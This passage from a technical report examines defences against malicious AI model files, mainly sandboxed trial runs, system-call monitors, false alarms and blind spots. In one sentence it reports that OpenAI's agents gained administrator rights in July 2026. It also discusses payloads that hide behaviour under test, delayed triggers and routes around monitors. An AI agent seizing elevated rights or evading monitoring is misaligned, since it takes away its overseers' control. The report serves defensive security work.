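PickleBall, Fickling and PyTorch's `weights_only` mode also rejected the file, but because their lists of permitted functions lacked some that the model needed. Fickling, for example, flagged `transformers`, Hugging Face's widely used library for language models, because it isn't part of Python's standard library. Four tools wrongly rejected the same file, so agreement between tools is weaker evidence than it may seem.

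Under the original label, ModelTracer's alert would have counted as a correct detection, and the tool's false-positive rate on the collection would have been zero. The 0.4% rate therefore depends on how one file is labeled. ModelTracer's 72 false alarms among about 13,000 files give a firmer estimate of 0.6%, or about 800 false alarms in 145,000 models.

Those 72 alarms may well have had the same cause, since Casey and colleagues thought that the software was probably testing the machine's networking.

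### Start-up work and hardware checks

The network test in `tinymodel` is an example of late initialisation, where a library delays some of its setup until a program first uses it. CUDA's start-up calls can cause false alarms in the same way.

A framework's routine hardware checks can also cause false alarms if the process uses the network. One of ModelShield's patterns matches when a process requests basic system information, connects to a remote machine and sends data, and many harmless programs do all three at some point.

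Legitimate downloads can cause false alerts. A model repository may hold only part of what a model needs, so the library fetches the rest during loading. Together with an ordinary hardware check, this connection may look like the theft of system information. A defender can avoid most of these alarms by downloading everything first and running the trial without network access.

### Usage statistics

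Some AI software collects information about the machine and sends it to an outside server. Its developers disclose this and do it to learn which hardware and models people use, but a monitor cannot identify that purpose from the system calls.

vLLM, a popular open-source inference server, is one example. The sample report in vLLM's *Usage stats* includes the operating system version, the amount of memory, the number and type of graphics processors, and the architecture of the model. vLLM also keeps a copy in a file under the user's home directory so that users can see what it collects. A monitor could therefore raise one alert for the connection and another for writing the file. The connection would probably also match a pattern like ModelShield's for stolen system information.

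Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference, another inference server, is more likely to look like malware checking in for instructions. According to Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics*, it sends a report when it starts, a "heartbeat" every 15 minutes while it runs, and another report when it stops. Each server therefore sends 96 heartbeats a day at almost perfectly regular intervals. Hugging Face's sample report includes details of the processor and memory, as well as the temperature and power use of the graphics processor.

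The circumstances in which software sends statistics can also mislead a defender who is recording normal behaviour:

- Text Generation Inference sends them only when it runs in a Docker container. A defender who recorded its behaviour outside Docker would see the heartbeats for the first time in production.
- TRL, a library for training language models, sends one message each time a program creates a trainer, the object that manages a training run, according to Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection*. However, Hugging Face says that TRL sends nothing in continuous-integration environments, where developers test software automatically. Such an environment is a natural place to record a baseline, but the baseline would not include this message.

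The simplest remedy is to turn off the statistics. vLLM stops collecting them if the user sets `VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS` or `DO_NOT_TRACK`, and Text Generation Inference has a start-up option that does the same. An older edition of Hugging Face's *Environment variables* explains that several of the company's libraries collect some data by default, and that `HF_HUB_DISABLE_TELEMETRY` disables this for all of them.

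Turning off statistics reporting is better than adding its destination to an allowlist, because the allowlist entry would leave a route out of the machine. Once reporting is off, any further connection to that destination is worth investigating, since it shows at least that somebody has changed a setting.

### Framework updates

A new version of a framework may open a file or start a program that the old version didn't. If nobody has updated the allowlist, every model that uses the new code will trigger an alert.

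A single framework update could cause false alerts on most models because a few frameworks dominate. PyTorch accounted for 93% of the models in Ali and Case's scan. If an update made PyTorch perform one unfamiliar action on every load, an outdated allowlist would flag about 135,000 of the 145,000 models, raising the false-positive rate from almost zero to more than 90%.

Such a failure would at least be obvious, and one new entry would fix it. An action that occurs only with a rare type of model would be harder to recognise as harmless. Digregorio and colleagues did not encounter such problems with the framework versions they tested, but they accept that a major change could require new entries and note that static scanners need maintenance too.

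### The cost of fewer false alarms

The easiest way to reduce false alerts is to finish all setup before monitoring begins, as RE-MOAT does. This takes the computer a few seconds at most, but someone has to work out what needs to be set up. Digregorio and colleagues found this effort hard to estimate, because one line of code may trigger several pieces of late setup, while a single library may need several lines.

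ModelShield's usual requirement for a harmful second step also prevents false alarms, at the price of missing some models that stop after the first.

A trial run can also help an analyst recheck files that static scanners have flagged. Only eight of the 565 files that the scanners flagged were malicious, so an analyst had to inspect about 70 files for each malicious one. At its average speed, ModelShield could run all 565 in under three hours and help the analyst decide which to inspect first. Dismissing the files it doesn't flag would be risky, since it missed three of the eight malicious ones.

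A person has to review the alerts that remain. If each of the 580 false alarms in the earlier example took as long as checking a new action for RE-MOAT (10 minutes to 3 hours), the total would be between about 97 and 1,740 hours. This is probably an overestimate, because an analyst who adds an entry to an allowlist has to consider every way an attacker could abuse it, which takes longer than deciding whether one file is harmless. Also, if many alerts share a cause, the analyst needs to understand it only once.

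The number of distinct causes is therefore a better guide to the workload than the number of alerts. To count causes, an analyst has to group alerts by file path, program or destination, so the monitor has to record those details. With RE-MOAT's records, an analyst could see at once that 72 alerts all involved the same loopback address.

Reviewing alerts also takes skill. In Casey and colleagues' study, a researcher with more than two years' experience examined the files that ModelTracer flagged, and a colleague with more than ten years' experience checked the conclusions. That was practical for 86 files but would be slow for several hundred a month.

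Language models can take over some of the work of checking alerts. In the SilentCall test, the Qwen3.5-2B judge cleared about 89% of the classifier's false alarms, and gpt-5-nano cleared about 96%. But gpt-5-nano was slower, and a company using it would have to send its agents' conversations to an outside provider.

These judges could see the user's request. A reviewer that sees only system calls has much less information. In Ali and Case's review, GPT-5.5 misread routine file checks and declared the harmless model malicious with high confidence.

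An analyst therefore can't safely use a language model's stated confidence to decide which alerts to skip. Ali and Case manually checked the models that GPT-5.5 flagged, so it created work for analysts as well as finding something they had missed. They don't say how many of the 10,000 models it flagged, so its false-positive rate is unknown. A 1% rate would have given them about 100 harmless models to inspect for the one malicious model it found.

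## What does monitoring miss, and what covers the gaps?

Unlike a false alarm, a missed attack produces no alert for an analyst to investigate, so researchers learn about a monitor's misses mainly by running it on files they already know to be malicious. Ali and Case did this with the PickleBall collection and worked out why ModelShield missed 37 of the collection's 84 malicious files.

### Why ModelShield missed 37 files

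| Cause | Files | Would the file do more on another machine? |
|---|---|---|
| The file ran but did nothing that ModelShield treats as harmful | 23 | Probably not |
| The payload needed a package missing from the test machine | 5 | Yes, if the package is there |
| The payload works only on Windows | 4 | Yes, on Windows |
| The payload needed a script that didn't come with the model | 2 | Only if the script is there |
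| A programming error stopped the payload | 2 | No |
| The collection's makers mislabelled a harmless file | 1 | No |

Most of the 23 only printed a message or wrote a file to an unimportant place. One opened a debugger and waited for someone to type a command. This could hang an unattended server, but it doesn't steal anything.

The nine files that needed Windows or a missing package are more dangerous, because a victim's machine may have what the test machine lacked. The packages included `requests`, which programs use to contact websites, and Pillow, which handles images. Both are common on machines used for AI work, so a model could pass the trial and its attack could still run when a user loads it.

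Installing the missing packages raised ModelShield's total to 52 of 84. The Windows payloads are harder to cover because ModelShield and RE-MOAT run only on Linux. Digregorio and colleagues removed three Windows-only files from their test. RE-MOAT appears to have caught the fourth, probably because its allowlists don't permit a model to try to start an unfamiliar program, even if the attempt fails.

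ModelShield missed three malicious models in the set of 10,000. One only read a sensitive file and would presumably behave the same on any machine. The two that crashed the framework are more worrying, because they may still load on a machine with a different framework version. ModelShield chooses from five prepared Python environments, each with a fixed version of a major framework.

### Trials that never finished

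Digregorio and colleagues excluded the 12% of files in their Hugging Face survey that needed missing packages, instead of counting them as harmless. A hub could likewise give a third verdict, "inconclusive", to any file that crashes, times out or lacks a package.

Static scanners should be able to return this verdict too. ModelAudit missed three of the 41 malicious models from spring 2026 because it did not finish analysing them. A hub that treated a timeout as a pass would have let all three through.

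Digregorio and colleagues suggest settling inconclusive cases by keeping several test environments and choosing one based on the model's metadata or the error from a first attempt. They also suggest installing missing packages automatically. This takes extra work, and installing a package can itself run malicious code, so the installation has to happen inside the sandbox.

Some models go untested because their files are too large. ModelShield accepts files of up to 5 GB, and the RE-MOAT survey discarded files above 16 GiB. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so ModelShield could test it only if the publisher had split it into smaller files.

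Tools may also not cover every model format or lifecycle phase. DynaHug could load only nine of the 41 malicious models, and four of those acted only during inference, which it doesn't monitor, so it could have caught only five. ModelShield and RE-MOAT cover more, but neither has rules for training, so a payload that ran only when a customer fine-tuned the model could evade both.

### Payloads that never run

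A static scanner can find a payload that crashes or one that targets Windows, because the instructions are in the file whether or not they run. ModelAudit missed only two malicious files in the PickleBall collection, so it must have flagged at least 35 of the 37 that ModelShield missed, but it also raised many false alarms.

A hub could reject every file that either PickleScan or ModelShield flags. ModelShield raised no false alarms on this collection, so the only false alarms would be PickleScan's 16. PickleScan missed five of the 84 malicious files, including the mislabelled one that ModelShield also missed, so together they would catch between 79 and 83.

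ModelShield would therefore add at most four detections to PickleScan's on this collection. That number understates the value of a trial run because, as Digregorio and colleagues point out, the collection contains well-known attacks, which scanner developers have had time to add to their rules. PickleScan missed many of the published disguises that ModelShield detected.

Digregorio and colleagues therefore recommend using several methods together. A static scanner quickly rejects known attacks (PickleScan takes a median of 0.07 seconds per model), a restricted loader blocks dangerous functions, and a trial run looks for new attacks and for those that act after loading. If the hub ran trials only on the files that the scanner flags, it would never test the attacks that the scanner missed.

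### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

A payload may wait for an input, date or setting that a trial run doesn't include. Suppose a trigger appears in a share $p$ of real requests. The chance that at least one of $n$ realistic test inputs contains it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the trigger appears in one request in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 inputs has about a 9.5% chance of including it. A service that handles 100,000 requests a day would receive it about ten times a day. ModelShield is even less likely to include the trigger in a trial, because it generates random inputs that may not resemble real requests.

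Production monitoring covers this gap best, but it puts real data at risk. The MOAT design lets a defender stop the model at its first unexpected action. This can prevent the theft, but one false alarm interrupts the service.

### Software that behaves differently under test

A program may also hide its malicious behavior if it detects that someone is testing it, a problem malware analysts have studied for years. Digregorio and colleagues say that RE-MOAT has no countermeasures against this, and they don't claim it can resist an attacker who tries to evade monitoring. They know of no model files in circulation that behave this way.

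That is only mildly reassuring, because a trial run is unlikely to catch a file that does nothing malicious during the trial. But analysts also inspect model files without running them, and the real-world malware they have described so far is fairly crude. For instance, the fake Qwen2 model started its reverse shell without requiring a special trigger.

Ali and Case argue that eBPF has an advantage over `ptrace` because the monitored process can't see it, which they say prevents a payload from detecting or evading the monitor. That claim is too strong because, even if the tracer is invisible, the test machine may differ from a production machine in other ways that a payload could detect.

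Containment helps, and so does monitoring in production, because the component is then doing its real job on a real machine. If it still avoids harmful actions whenever a monitor is present, it does no damage to the host until someone turns the monitor off.

### Theft through a permitted service

A component can send stolen data to a service it is allowed to use, and the connection may look routine. The most dependable defence is to keep secrets out of the component's reach. A defender can run the component under its own user account, give it access only to the model's folder and leave access keys out of its environment variables. With this setup, the payload in `test-lora-weights` could still have sent out the machine's name and system version, but it would have found no keys in those variables.

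ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, similarly limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs to work.

This is harder for agents because some of their tasks require a key. The defender can issue a key that works only for one task and expires soon afterwards, which limits what a thief can do with it.

Operators can't block access to data that a system needs. For example, an inference server has to read its users' prompts, so a compromised component could copy them to any outside service the server is allowed to contact. Removing that service from the allowlist would prevent this, but if the server needs the service, part of this gap will remain.

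### Activity outside the record

ModelShield records system calls from eight categories, including file, network, process and memory operations. RE-MOAT assigns a meaning to every system call on 64-bit Linux, but its trace omits anything a leftover process does after the loading or inference call.

After a trial, the defender can delete the whole sandbox, which removes any such process. In production, a general monitor such as Falco can cover the entire machine for as long as it runs, though with looser rules.

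A damaged or hostile file may also exploit a flaw in the framework's own code. Ali and Case acknowledge that such a file could crash the framework without producing a recognisable sequence of system calls. Security updates reduce this risk and containment limits the damage, but neither helps the monitor detect the flaw.

The most serious blind spot is an intruder who controls the kernel, because every monitor on the machine depends on it. Ali and Case exclude this scenario from their study, but OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights in July 2026, which shows that the risk is real.

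Records that left the machine before the takeover remain useful, so a monitor should send events elsewhere as they occur. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency wrote with six partner agencies, recommends backup storage that nobody can alter, especially for logs. The defender has to pay for the storage and protect the sensitive information in it.

After a machine is taken over, a network sensor on separate equipment can still record its connections. Actions that stay within the machine are much harder to recover, and the defender can no longer trust the machine's logs. The safest response is to rebuild the machine from a clean copy.

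### Keeping code from loading

Data-only formats and restricted loaders close several gaps because they block malicious instructions from running, including those designed to activate on a certain date or stay inactive during tests. Their main drawback is compatibility, since both `weights_only` and PickleBall rejected many harmless files.

PickleBall wrongly rejected some models for several reasons, including that they needed an older function that wasn't on its list or loaded a second pickle file during inference. Digregorio and colleagues turned off the frameworks' own protections in their tests, partly because users who can't load a model may do the same.

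Converting a model to a data-only format makes it easier to load safely later. But someone has to load the original once to convert it, preferably in a sandbox, and any custom code the model needs still needs a separate check. Conversion also doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights.

### Checking where a file came from

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Even a small change to the file produces a different code, so a user can check whether a downloaded model matches the one its developer released. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for model components they share.

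The check is easy, but the hash has to come from the right source. The fake Qwen2 file would not have matched a hash from Qwen2's real developer. But the uploader could have published a correct hash of the malicious file in the same repository, and a user who relied on it would have learned only that the download was complete.

The defender can also record the model's hash during the trial run and have the production server refuse any file with a different hash, so an uploader can't replace the tested model with a malicious version unnoticed. Hash checks don't show that the original developer is trustworthy or that nobody tampered with the training data.

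### Models on a provider's machines

Many organisations use a model through a provider's interface instead of running it themselves. They see their own requests and the model's answers, but not the files, processes or connections on the provider's servers. If malicious code there copied a customer's prompts, the customer's monitor would record only an ordinary request.

The customer can still monitor its own software. An agent's harness may run on the customer's machine even if the model runs elsewhere, so a host monitor can record the system calls from any command the harness executes there. The customer can also limit the damage by leaving secrets out of its prompts.

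The customer has to rely on contracts and audits to cover the provider's side. A contract can require the provider to monitor its servers, keep logs and report intrusions by a fixed deadline, and an independent audit can check whether the provider does so. Audits cost money and usually examine only some systems for a limited time. A small customer may not be able to negotiate special contract terms.

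ETSI requires organisations to carry out due diligence on external providers and recommends checking that those providers follow the standard. It also recommends that contracts with cloud companies support its requirements for secure infrastructure. The NSA guidance excludes organisations that only use AI systems deployed by others.

Between audits, the customer has no independent way to know what happens on the provider's machines.

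### What official guidance asks for

For organisations that run models themselves, the NSA and its partners recommend many of the defences described here:

- Inspect a downloaded model in a secure development zone before using it in the normal business environment, and scan it for malicious code if an approved AI scanner is available.
- Run models in hardened containers or virtual machines.
- Monitor the network and give firewalls an allowlist.
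- Log inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, with automatic alerts.
- Scan models and their host environments continuously for signs of tampering.

The agencies also recommend monitoring the system's general behaviour, but they don't specifically mention the files a model opens or the programs it starts. An organisation could log every prompt and answer, as they advise, and still have no record of a payload starting a shell.

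The advice follows general security goals developed by NIST, the US standards institute, and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. It is more than two years old but still in use. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that newer guidance refers readers to it and to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

That newer guidance is a March 2026 update on AI supply chains by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and agencies from seven other countries, including the NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. According to NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), it covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services, and encourages organisations to combine several layers of defence. MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the update added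 quarantine and testing for AI data before full adoption, which extends the idea of a trial period from models to data.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives separate guidance to organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate AI agents. The risks it covers include those from the components and outside systems that agents use. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on May 1 with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

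ETSI's standard is more formal because it separates requirements from recommendations. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, it builds on the UK government's code of practice and on earlier guidelines from British and American agencies. Its main provisions on monitoring are:

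| What an operator does | Status |
|---|---|
| Log system and user actions | Required |
| Analyse the logs for anomalies, security breaches and unexpected behaviour | Recommended |
| Monitor the AI system's internal states where this helps security | Recommended |
| Monitor performance for changes that could affect security | Recommended |

Operators must also re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, and they could do a trial run at the same time. But ETSI doesn't specify which system actions operators must log. An operator could arguably meet the logging requirement by recording logins and configuration changes, without recording which files a model opens or having anyone read the logs.
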